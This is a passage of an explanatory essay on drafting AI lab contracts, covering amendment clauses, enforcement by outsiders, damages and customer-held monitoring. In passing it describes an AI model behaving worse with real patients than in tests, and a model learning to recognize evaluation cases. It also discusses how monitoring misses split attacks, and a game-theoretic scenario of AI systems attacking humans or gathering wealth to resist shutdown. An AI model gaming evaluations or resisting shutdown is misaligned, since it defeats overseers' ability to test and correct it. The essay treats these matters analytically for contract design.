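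In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

### Monitoring without handing over the data

In November, Anthropic opened the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had announced in September for customers who want to hold their own monitoring data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer encrypts the stored prompts and answers with its own keys, and an automated system searches the data for patterns such as signs of stolen credentials or an agent exploiting a flaw to enter a database it shouldn't. When the system finds one, it sends the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or answers. On Amazon Bedrock and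 Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also lets customers hold the data. The main difference is that OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic says its alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there".

| Arrangement | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
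|---|---|---|
| Automated screening with no storage | A dangerous request, or abuse within one conversation | Attacks spread over several conversations |
| Keeping only flagged items | The same, with a person to check whether the flag was right | Requests that look harmless on their own |
| Monitoring data the customer holds | Patterns across one customer's conversations | Attacks split between customers, and misuse the customer ignores |
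| The lab keeps everything for 30 days | Patterns across conversations and possibly across customers | Attacks that take longer than 30 days |

A filter can detect two hours of cruelty to a model even if the lab stores none of the conversation, because chat software often resends the whole conversation with each new message. But the filter would miss a user who started a new chat every five minutes.

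Keeping only flagged items is a reasonable compromise for a law firm, since most of its work would never reach the lab's storage. But the reviewer sees only what the classifier flagged. If the classifier missed the question about remote access, nobody can retrieve it later to help interpret the question about the software flaw.

Letting customers hold their own data looks like the best arrangement for most large customers, provided that the contract adds a duty to report. Without that duty, a company whose managers are misusing the model could delete the alert. The contract could require the customer to tell the lab within 48 hours what kind of serious incident it has confirmed and what it has done about it, without sending any conversations. The lab could also receive an automatic count of serious alerts, so it would notice if the customer reported none of them. If the customer didn't respond,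 the lab could suspend its access.

None of these systems is built to detect a model that gives worse medical advice to real patients than it does in tests. Somebody has to compare the model's answers with what happened to the patients, and the hospital has those records. It could appoint an independent evaluator as its data processor to examine a sample. The IAPP article reports that customers already ask suppliers to keep logs of how their AI systems operate. This is hard to reconcile with zero retention by the supplier, but the hospital can have both if it keeps the logs itself.

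The hospital also needs to keep records long enough to investigate faults. If it deletes them after 30 days, the evidence of a fault discovered on day 45 will be gone. The contract should therefore require the hospital to keep a small sample for longer, and to pause automatic deletion when a safety trigger occurs until the evaluator has finished. The GDPR doesn't let anyone keep personal data longer than they need it, so both the sample and the pause should have an end date.

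## Changing the terms after signature

A year after the hospital group signs the specimen clause, the lab might want to change it. The lab could add a rule, such as a duty to let the model end abusive conversations, or weaken a promise, such as by giving itself 30 days instead of 72 hours to suspend a faulty model. Labs usually claim both powers in a single unilateral-modification clause, which lets one party change the contract without the other's agreement. Most of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied contain such a clause.

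Under US law, a lab can usually add a safety or welfare rule partway through a contract if it gives proper notice, applies the rule only to future use, and keeps to subjects the contract already covers. Whether it can weaken a promise depends much more on the contract's wording. If the lab can change anything at any time, it may never have made a binding promise.

Most of the US cases are about arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Typically a customer sues, the company insists on arbitration, and the customer replies that the clause doesn't bind anyone. These cases are only a rough guide to how a court would treat a safety promise, because American courts are protective of the right to a jury trial and the people suing were consumers or employees. A hospital with its own lawyers might get less sympathy.

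### Adding a rule

In 1992 Bank of America enclosed a half-page notice with its customers' monthly statements. Under the new terms, either side could have an arbitrator or a referee decide any dispute about an account. The bank relied on its credit card agreement, which let it change "any term, condition, service or feature" at any time.

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held that the bank's notice adding a term on how to resolve disputes didn't bind cardholders. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which limits how a party may use a power to change the terms. The bank could change terms on subjects that the original agreement covered, such as fees. But the agreement didn't cover how to resolve disputes, so customers hadn't agreed to let the bank add an entirely new kind of term. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in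 which a different bank could raise its charge for bounced checks because customers had agreed to its "present and future" charges.

This limit matters to most customers outside Europe, because Anthropic chooses California law for their contracts. A new ban on using Claude to set bail would easily satisfy it, because the contract already includes a list of forbidden uses. The cruelty clause is a closer case, because a customer could argue that the usage policy had been about protecting people and that a duty to treat the model decently was a new kind of term. That argument would probably fail, because the customer had agreed to follow rules on how it uses the model, and the cruelty clause is another such rule. A customer could much more easily resist a new duty to pay for research into AI welfare.

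Courts also disagree about how strict the limit is. The court in *Mandel v. Household Bank (Nevada)* concluded that the earlier ruling didn't prevent a bank from adding an arbitration clause.

The lab must also tell the customer about the new rule. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007) describes the case of Joe Douglas, who bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. America Online passed its customers on to Talk America, which posted a revised contract on its website without telling them. The new contract added charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site.

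The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Douglas in 2007. It treated the revised contract as an offer, which he couldn't accept without knowing it existed. The court held that customers don't have to keep checking a website for changes, especially since they would have to compare every word with the old version to find them.

Many AI customers are in a similar position to Douglas. A hospital's software sends requests to the model day and night, but perhaps nobody at the hospital has opened the lab's legal pages since signing. Continued use is weak evidence that the hospital agreed to new terms. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*, and FindLaw both pointed out that the ruling didn't address a customer who might agree at the outset to be bound by whatever the company posts later. Whether OpenAI can enforce its terms,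 which count continued use as acceptance, depends partly on how courts treat such agreements.

Email notice mostly solves the problem if it reaches the right person. Anthropic announced the cruelty clause 35 days before it took effect, which gave customers who got the message time to prepare. A hospital's contract should list an email address that both its lawyers and its clinical safety staff read, rather than the address of the engineer who opened the account, who may have left.

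The hospital has no matching power to add rules. If it learns something alarming about the model after signing, it needs the lab's agreement to add a new duty to the contract.

### When a promise was never binding

An illusory promise leaves its maker free not to perform. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland used two standard examples to explain this in *Holloman v. Circuit City Stores, Inc* (2005). A company that hires an agent for three years but can end the arrangement whenever it likes has promised the agent nothing. If the company must give 30 days' notice, it has made a real promise because it has committed to at least 30 days of work.

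La'Tia Holloman applied for a job at Circuit City, an electronics retailer, in 2001. The company would consider her only if she signed an agreement to arbitrate. She later quit, alleging sexual harassment, and wanted to sue in court. Circuit City could change its arbitration rules only on December 31 and after 30 days' written notice. It also had to arbitrate any claim that had arisen before the change.

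In *Holloman v. Circuit City* (2006), Maryland's highest court held that the agreement was binding. Circuit City couldn't get out of its promise for 364 days of the year, so the promise had some substance.

Blockbuster, a video rental chain, had given itself much more freedom. Its terms let it make any changes "with or without notice", effective as soon as it posted them. Customers sued under a privacy law because Blockbuster's website had passed their rental choices to Facebook, which showed them to their friends. Blockbuster asked for arbitration. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), a federal district court in Texas found the arbitration clause illusory because Blockbuster could have rewritten it after a dispute began and applied the new version to that dispute. Blockbuster had never tried to do this, but the judge thought that having the power was enough.

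In the Fourth Circuit's *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025), Tiffany Johnson and Tracy Crider sued over credit card interest that they considered illegal. Continental could change any term "in our sole discretion", but had to give whatever notice the law required. It had already used this power in 2022 to remove a promise to advance the filing fees for arbitration, and gave notice only by posting the new agreement on its website.

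Two of the three judges held that Continental's promise to arbitrate was illusory. They reasoned that a promise to do what the law already requires adds nothing, and that notice after the fact doesn't restrain anyone. The cardholders had a right to close their accounts, but Continental could have removed that right too. The third judge, Paul Niemeyer, objected that the whole credit card industry changes its terms this way, and that a customer who dislikes a change can close the account by phone. The majority stressed that it was applying Maryland law and that other states could decide differently.

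Other companies have lost for similar reasons. In May 2025 the Fourth Circuit relied on its Continental ruling to decide against another finance company. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Arbitration Clause Rendered Illusory and Unenforceable by Unilateral Amendment Clause* (2024) describes the same result for an online retailer in Virginia that could change its terms without notice.

Anthropic's clause, which normally requires 30 days' notice, is much closer to Circuit City's than to Blockbuster's. OpenAI's is a little weaker, because OpenAI decides which changes are material enough to need notice. A court would probably treat a safety promise under either clause as valid, but that would protect the hospital for only 30 days. A lab could promise to suspend faulty models within 72 hours and delete that promise a month later.

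### When a lab weakens a binding promise

In the arbitration cases, the companies lost because their own promises were illusory. But if a hospital sued a lab for breaking a safety promise, the lab itself might argue that the promise was illusory, and the hospital would lose if the argument succeeded.

Courts can avoid this perverse result. The California Court of Appeal treated the risk of an illusory contract as a reason to limit the bank's power to change the terms. The contract as a whole is also unlikely to fail. In the Continental case, Judge James Wynn explained that Maryland treats an arbitration clause as a separate agreement that needs its own consideration, while payment for services may be enough to support the rest of the contract. The hospital pays for the model, so the lab can't easily claim that it got nothing for its safety promise.

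The closest precedent for weakening a promise is a 1924 case, cited by the California court, in which a savings bank had promised to pay interest on deposits. Depositors had agreed that the bank could amend its bylaws without notice or consent, and the bank amended them to stop paying interest on accounts that had been dormant for ten years. When some of those accounts passed to the state, California challenged the change and won. Even a broad power to amend didn't let the bank take away something so central without telling the depositors and getting their agreement.

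A hospital could argue that the lab's safety promise is just as central, particularly if the lab used it to win the contract. The duty of good faith would help the hospital. The California court quoted a legal scholar's view that a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion to take back an opportunity it gave up by signing. A lab that promised to suspend a faulty model, found a fault, and then deleted the promise to protect its sales would fit that description well. The hospital would have a weaker case if the lab extended the deadline because two earlier suspensions had gone badly when staff had only 72 hours.

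The contract should make it harder for the lab to change the consequences of something that has already happened. The Texas judge in the Blockbuster case pointed to a clause that had survived in an earlier case and that barred the company from applying an amendment to disputes it already knew about. A safety contract needs a slightly wider clause, which applies the old terms to any fault the lab knew about before the change. If the clause covered only triggers that had already occurred, a lab that found a fault could weaken the terms before the Evaluator discovered it.

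### Quiet changes and the FTC

A customer can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

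The agency had acted on this principle before. Almost twenty years earlier, according to The Record, it had charged the company behind "Hooked on Phonics", a reading program, with changing its privacy policy to allow data sharing without telling customers or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against the genetic testing company 1Health.

The warning concerns consumers' data, so it applies to a safety promise only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If a lab sold subscriptions by promising to withdraw any model that failed a safety test, then quietly deleted the promise, its subscribers would have paid for something they didn't get.

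The FTC's blog post isn't binding law, and the agency's leadership has changed since 2024. The FTC's website still listed the post in May 2026, although Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three other posts about AI from the same period were gone. A new rule on changed terms also looks unlikely. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reported that a senior FTC official said in January 2026 there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans.

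The FTC still pursues broken promises. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency no longer treats AI tools as unlawful just because someone could misuse them, but still brings cases over false claims about AI products. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their models' output toward goals users wouldn't expect. Under the proposal, a company could avoid deceiving people by disclosing those goals, but not if it buried the disclosure in its terms of service. Editing those terms seems no better as a way to tell customers that the company has dropped a safety promise.

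This kind of enforcement can also discourage promises. After the FTC brought a case against OkCupid and its owner Match over their data practices, ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* advised companies not to write "we never" or "we always" unless they know the statement is true and will stay true until the next update. A lab that follows this sound legal advice will publish vaguer safety commitments.

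### Changed terms in the European Union

The EU protects consumers much better than businesses. Its 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term doesn't bind the consumer if it puts them at a significant disadvantage, contrary to good faith. An annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including one that lets the supplier change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. A supplier can still reserve the right to change the terms of an open-ended contract if it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract.

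The directive protects a safety promise better than the American doctrine does. A European court that finds a change clause unfair strikes out the clause and leaves the promise in force, whereas a promise that a US court finds illusory cannot be enforced.

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive adds rules for services that a consumer uses over time, such as a chatbot subscription. Suppliers must keep the service up to the standard that the contract and the law require. They can make changes beyond this only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the supplier explains the change clearly. If a change makes the service more than slightly harder to access or use, the supplier must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge, unless the supplier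 lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

That right to leave has the same weakness as the one in OpenAI's business terms. Loosening a filter usually makes a chatbot easier to use, so the consumer probably can't leave over the change, even if they subscribed because of the filter.

A hospital is not a consumer, so it generally gets no help from either directive. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, may help because it protects businesses from certain unfair terms imposed by another business, but it covers only terms about data access and use and related matters such as liability. For example, the Act presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the business that imposed it substantially change the price, or the kind or amount of data to be shared, when the contract gives no valid reason for the change and gives the other business no right to leave.

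The hospital might be able to use the Data Act's general test of fairness if a lab rewrote its promises about keeping patients' conversations, but the Act wouldn't help if the lab rewrote its promise to withdraw a dangerous model. To use the test, the hospital must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed, so it should ask for better wording before it signs, even when it expects a refusal, and keep the reply.

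### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a model's release if its safety measures fell behind the model's capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That worry is reasonable, and people had raised it long before 2026. But no customer contract contained the commitment, so anyone who had chosen Anthropic because of it got no vote on the change and no refund.

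Suppose that a hospital had signed a two-year agreement in January 2026 and that the agreement had incorporated the policy. The result would have depended on a few words:

| Wording in the hospital's contract | Effect of the February change |
|---|---|
| The policy "as updated from time to time" | The hospital's contract changes too |
| The policy, with no version or date | The two sides argue over which version they meant |
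| The policy "as in force on January 15, 2026" | Anthropic still owes the hospital the old commitment |

Even with the third wording, Anthropic wouldn't have had to pause anything that February. It would have owed a pause only if one of its models had outgrown the required safeguards, and Anthropic itself judged whether that had happened. Since October 2024, the old policy had also allowed lower safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A contract that froze the policy would have kept this exception. Anthropic could also have ended a standard contract with 30 days' notice, so the hospital would have needed to negotiate the removal of that right.

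Anthropic also seems unlikely to sign such a term. A pause in training would affect every customer and every future model, and no lab will readily let one hospital's contract decide that. The hospital would gain little, because halting work on a future model would not help patients who rely on the current one.

A more modest term could have made a difference by requiring Anthropic to give the hospital 90 days' notice before weakening the policy, explain why, and let the hospital leave without penalty. It could also have required Anthropic to keep the old safeguards on the model the hospital was using. Anthropic could still have changed its policy, but if all its largest customers had had this term in their contracts, it would have had to consider how many of them would leave.

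### Drafting against weakening

A drafter has four main ways to protect a promise, and their effects differ greatly when the evidence changes. The table applies each to the specimen clause. In the middle column, the lab wants an easier deadline, and in the last column, researchers discover that the model has learned to recognize even the realistic cases in the Agreed Test.

| Protection | The lab wants 30 days instead of 72 hours | The Agreed Test stops working |
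|---|---|---|
| Frozen annex | It needs the hospital's signature | The bad test stays until both sides sign a new one |
| Changes only towards more protection | It can't have them | The lab can replace the test if the new one is clearly stricter |
| Long notice and a right to leave | It gets them, and the hospital may go | The lab can replace the test after the notice period |
| Consent of a named outsider | It must persuade the outsider | The outsider can approve a better test |

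A frozen annex is a dated copy of the safety terms, attached to the contract, that neither side can change alone. It is the easiest protection to write and enforce, but its rules stay the same even when the evidence changes. A lab could pass a worthless test every month for two years, truthfully report that it had met its obligations, and have little reason to agree to a harder test. If a welfare assessment showed that a required precaution made no difference to the model, a customer who liked the precaution could still refuse to drop it, or ask for a discount in return. An expiry date limits these problems because it makes both sides review the annex.

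If the contract lets the lab make only changes that increase protection, the lab can respond to bad news without a new signature. But people can disagree about what counts as more protection. Letting large customers hold their own monitoring data protects their secrets but may help an attacker who splits the work between several companies. Letting a model end conversations with abusive patients could endanger a patient who is ill. The contract should therefore specify who is to be protected and preferably how to measure that protection, for instance by the share of unsafe answers.

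A rule that a company can never withdraw a precaution also discourages it from trying new ones, such as Anthropic's experiment with a conversation-ending feature. A trial period helps, because the company could test a new safeguard for six months before it became permanent.

Long notice with a right to leave is the protection labs are most likely to accept, because they can still change the terms. It gives the customer time to find another supplier but doesn't preserve the promise, and other suppliers may promise even less. The notice period also has to be longer than the switch takes. If the hospital needs five months to test a new triage model, 30 days' notice doesn't give it enough time to switch before the new terms apply.

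Leaving must also be affordable. At the invented price of $250,000 a month, a hospital that left with ten months remaining and still owed its full minimum spend would pay $2.5 million for a service it had stopped using. Exercising the right to leave should cancel that debt. The lab should also be unable to remove the right on its own. In the Continental case, cardholders had a right to leave, but the company could have deleted it.

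Requiring a named outsider's consent to changes is the most flexible protection, because the outsider can approve a sensible change and refuse a self-serving one. It matters most for welfare terms, because the lab and the hospital can agree to drop a term they both find inconvenient, even if it is in a frozen annex. Requiring an independent welfare assessor's consent might stop them, though they could try to delete that requirement too, unless the assessor had its own rights under the contract.

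An outside party that must approve changes to the contract costs money, can be slow, and may grow too friendly with the lab. It may also refuse the job unless somebody covers its legal risk. The contract should set a deadline for its answer, block the change if it doesn't answer, and name a replacement in case it closes.

These protections work better together. The following paragraphs, which are also invented, could join the specimen clause:

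1. The Lab may add or tighten a safeguard at once. It shall explain the change within five days. If the change stops a use that the Customer relies on, the Customer may leave.
2. The Lab may weaken a safety or welfare promise only with the Evaluator's written consent and after 90 days' notice to the Customer. The Customer may leave during that time, recover its prepaid fees and owe no further minimum spend. For a welfare promise, the independent welfare assessor takes the Evaluator's place.
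3. If the parties disagree about whether a change weakens a promise, the person whose consent paragraph 2 would require decides.
4. No change applies to a safety trigger that occurred, or to a fault that the Lab knew about, before the change took effect.
5. If the Evaluator reports that the Agreed Test no longer works, it shall propose a replacement. The replacement takes effect after 30 days unless the Lab or the Customer shows that it is unreasonable.
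6. Only a document that both parties have signed can change these paragraphs.

A lab's lawyers would probably object most to the fifth paragraph, because it lets an outsider rewrite a test that could cost the lab $100,000 a month in credits for triage alone. They could fairly ask that any replacement test keep the same pass marks, so that the Evaluator could change how it looks for a fault but not how serious a fault must be to fail the test. The hospital could accept that for a one-year contract. For a longer one, it should ask for a yearly review of the pass marks, since an error rate that seems good in 2026 may be considered too high by 2029.

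## Who can enforce the promise, and what they can recover

If the lab in the specimen clause keeps a faulty model running, the hospital can bring a claim because it is a party to the contract. But it might choose not to, either because the lab offers a discount in return for silence or because the hospital doesn't want patients to hear that a faulty model had been sorting them by urgency. It has even less reason to enforce a welfare promise, since it loses nothing when the lab breaks one. A drafter should therefore consider who else could bring the claim and what they could recover.

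### People outside the contract

Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The main exception is a third-party beneficiary, someone outside the contract who may enforce it because the parties intended it to benefit that person. An outsider who just happens to gain from a contract doesn't qualify.

In 2005, workers at Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Walmart and tried to use this exception. Walmart had written a code of conduct in 1992 on matters such as pay, hours and child labor, and had made it part of its supply contracts. The workers alleged that Walmart had announced 92% of its 2004 audits in advance, that it pressured inspectors to write good reports, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the workers even though it assumed that all of these allegations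 were true.

In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the court held that workers could not enforce a contract clause saying that Walmart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to monitor the standards. "Will" usually signals a duty, but this sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the paragraph let Walmart cancel a supplier's orders but set no consequence if Walmart failed to inspect. Judge Ronald Gould, writing for the court, concluded that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect and had not taken on a duty to do so.

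The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to Walmart to maintain decent conditions. The court answered that a beneficiary can recover only from whoever made the promise, which here was the suppliers, not Walmart.

A charity that tried to enforce the cruelty clause against Anthropic would fail for the same reasons.

Patients would have a better argument under the specimen clause, because the lab does make a promise there that protects them. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court asked whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract, and whether a lawsuit by the outsider would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The hospital and the lab would probably say they never expected thousands of patients to sue. A sentence stating who may enforce the clause would avoid most of this dispute.

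English law is more predictable. Under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so. The outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties didn't intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider needn't exist yet. A contract signed today could therefore give rights to an AI welfare regulator that a government sets up in 2030.

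The outsider gets the same remedies as a party, subject to the same limits on liability. Once the outsider tells the lab it accepts the term, the lab and the customer generally can't remove the outsider's rights without its consent. This would help the welfare assessor whose approval the amendment clause requires. But the contract can override this protection, so the drafter should check for a sentence that lets the two parties change any term without the outsider's consent.

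A British hospital that signs Anthropic's standard terms probably can't rely on the Act, because Anthropic chooses Irish law for UK business customers. Irish law largely keeps the older rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The hospital would need to negotiate for English law, or have the outsider sign the contract too.

### Why the model can't sue

The 1999 Act gives rights to "a person", and a court would almost certainly not read that to include a model. Naming Claude as a beneficiary would therefore achieve nothing by itself.

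The closest American precedent is *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, took photographs of himself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a wildlife photographer. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Naruto because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly authorize animals to sue, and it ordered PETA's side to pay Slater's legal fees for the appeal.

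The court accepted that Naruto met the constitutional requirements for bringing a case. Judge Carlos Bea wrote that the court's own precedent required this. The case failed because of the statute, which a legislature could change. Banner Witcoff's *Monkey See, Monkey Do* noted that the court also "gravely doubt[ed]" that PETA could act as Naruto's "next friend", someone who sues for a person who can't do so alone. A welfare group that appointed itself as Claude's representative should expect the same doubt.

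Some state legislatures have moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognizing it in 2024. Ohio lawmakers proposed a similar law in 2025. Under these laws a model can't hold rights, but a hospital and a lab can still agree on how to treat it, just as people make enforceable contracts about paintings and historic buildings, which have no rights either.

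### The proposal to give AI systems contract rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let some future AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They mean systems that can plan and whose own goals conflict with ours. Their main reason is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether these systems are conscious.

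The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, even though both prefer peace to mutual attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An AI then does better by attacking whether it expects humans to be peaceful (4 instead of 3) or to try to shut it down (1 instead of 0). Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1.

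Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade raises the value of peace by 2 for each of them, to 5. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But neither will trade much without some assurance that the other will pay, which contract law provides. Salib and Goldstein think rules protecting AI wellbeing would do less for safety on their own, because humans would gain little from keeping them.

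Peace is still fragile in this example because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. So contract rights help only if each side trusts the other to prefer trade.

A more serious objection is that the payoffs could change, because a system that became powerful enough to take what it wanted would have little reason to keep buying it. Economists would reply that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because their time is limited, but that doesn't guarantee that the trade will pay humans enough to live on. AI systems that own property could also accumulate wealth and use it to hire people or buy computing power, which would make them harder to shut down.

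Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant feared in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that companies would use artificial legal persons to avoid liability. If a model with $100 in assets had signed the contract with the hospital, the hospital might win its case and recover only $100.

It is also unclear who the contracting party would be. A lab can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and a promise by one copy might not bind the others. The lab could also train the model to accept any terms the lab offered. These problems may be solvable, but solving them would require legislation. For now, a drafter has to give the claim to a human or an organization.

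### Appointing someone to enforce the promise

American law already lets people enforce a trust on a pet's behalf. In a trust, a trustee holds property for someone's benefit, and that person can normally go to court if the trustee misuses it. A pet can't, so the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows someone else to do it. Under section 408, the person who sets up the trust can appoint an enforcer, and if they don't, a court can. Anyone interested in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint an enforcer or remove one.

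Section 409 allows a similar trust for a purpose that isn't charitable and has no particular beneficiary, such as maintaining a grave. The standard version limits enforcement to 21 years. Section 408 covers only animals, so a trust to look after a retired model's weights would probably have to use section 409. California has its own law on trusts for pets but hasn't adopted the code, so the trust might need to be in another state.

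The appointed enforcer can take the trustee to court, but trust law doesn't give either of them a claim against the lab. If a foundation put $500,000 into a trust to preserve a model and the lab then deleted the only copy, the trustee would still have the money but no model to preserve. The trust therefore also needs a contractual promise from the lab, which is easiest to get by having the trustee sign the contract along with the customer.

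A trust is useful when somebody has to hold money or model weights for years. If the only task is to check that a lab published a welfare assessment, it is simpler to name a nonprofit in the contract and give it the right to sue.

### What the factory safety Accord achieved

The clothing industry has tested this arrangement on a large scale. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Within weeks, fashion brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord required the brands to make their suppliers fix hazards by set deadlines and to agree on commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs.

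The Walmart workers lost because they were not parties to the contract. The unions were parties to the Accord, so they could bring claims themselves without having to prove that anyone had meant to benefit them.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the unions brought two cases, one in July 2016 and another that October, each against a global brand. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear both. The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, about two months before the hearing on whether they had breached the Accord.

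IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) describes the second case. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and each had at least one high-risk hazard, such as missing fire doors. The brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting supply-chain workers.

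That is only about $13,000 a factory, but the claim had some effect before anyone paid. One factory's completed repairs rose from roughly 50% to more than 90% in the year after the unions filed. Many others stayed near 50%, so the threat of arbitration wasn't enough for every supplier. Both brands eventually met their settlement terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

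The current agreement, the International Accord (2023), sends disputes to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side can appeal to a single arbitrator in The Hague. The arbitrator's award is binding, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce it. The agreement runs to the end of 2026 and renews for three years unless a party gave notice by early October. By September 2026, it had 300 brands, its most so far.

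A patients' group and an AI welfare nonprofit might sign an AI version of the Accord alongside the lab and a group of hospitals. The tribunal in the Accord cases kept the brands' names secret, which spared them most of the bad publicity, so an AI contract should require the arbitrator to publish the lab's name and the result. The cases also took 15 to 17 months to settle. A model that sorts emergency patients can do a lot of damage in that time, so the contract should provide for an emergency arbitrator who can order a suspension within days.

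Getting a lab to sign is the hardest part. The brands joined after a disaster put their industry on front pages around the world, and no AI lab has faced anything comparable over its treatment of models.

### Damages when nobody lost money

Damages for breach of contract normally put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. If the lab ignores a trigger and the hospital has to hire nurses to recheck every answer, the hospital can claim their wages. Damages compensate for losses rather than risks, so if the hospital doesn't discover the breach until later and no patient was harmed, it may recover almost nothing, even though the lab put patients' lives at serious risk.

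Damages are even harder to recover for a broken welfare promise. If a lab deletes weights it had promised to keep, the hospital's costs don't change. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence*, a summary from a contract law textbook, calls the English version of this problem a legal "black hole". The party that received the promise has no financial loss to claim, and under the traditional rule the outsider who suffered can't sue. The 1999 Act lets some outsiders sue, but a charity that enforces a welfare promise won't have lost money either.

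Courts sometimes award a modest sum for a disappointed preference. In the English case *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1995), a builder made a swimming pool shallower than the contract required. The pool was safe and its value was unaffected, and the owner received £2,500 rather than the £21,560 that rebuilding would have cost. A hospital could improve its chances of a similar award by giving the welfare term a separate price, such as $5,000 a month. If the lab then ignored the term, the hospital could argue that it had paid for something it never received.

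The claimant ordinarily can't recover the lab's profits from the breach. English courts can order a party to hand over such profits, as they did in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) to a former spy who had published his memoirs, but only in exceptional cases. American courts are also cautious about ordering this.

The liability cap limits what a customer can recover, even for a large loss. At the specimen contract's invented price of $250,000 a month, OpenAI's cap of twelve months' fees would be $3 million. A customer can ask for a higher cap for safety breaches, or for no cap if the lab knew about the fault and kept the model running.

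### Fixing the sum in advance

A liquidated-damages clause would avoid these problems. But courts won't enforce a fixed sum they regard as a penalty, and they differ on what counts as one.

California law presumes that a fixed sum for breach of a business contract is valid unless the party that wants to avoid paying shows it was unreasonable when the two sides signed. Courts ask whether the sum bore a reasonable relationship to the losses the two sides could have anticipated. A daily sum based on the cost of extra nurses should pass this test. A $10 million payment for a late welfare assessment probably wouldn't, because the hospital could not have expected to lose close to that much.

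English courts consider a wider range of interests. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed the two-hour free limit at a shopping center's car park and was charged £85. The car park's operator had lost nothing, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time. A customer could argue that it had a legitimate interest in how a lab treats its models, though no court has decided whether that counts. Irish courts have stayed closer to the older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss, which makes a welfare payment harder to defend under Anthropic's standard terms for Europe.

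A drafter can reduce the risk by changing the price instead of punishing a breach. If the fee is $250,000 a month while an independent assessor's welfare recommendations are in effect and $230,000 while they aren't, the lab can choose either. A court is less likely to call that a penalty if the choice is real. But a lab willing to give up $20,000 a month can ignore the recommendations without breaking any promise.

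### Orders to perform, and the right to leave

A court or arbitrator can also order the lab to do what it promised. In common-law systems this remedy is available mainly when money would be inadequate, so the difficulty of measuring the loss helps the customer's case.

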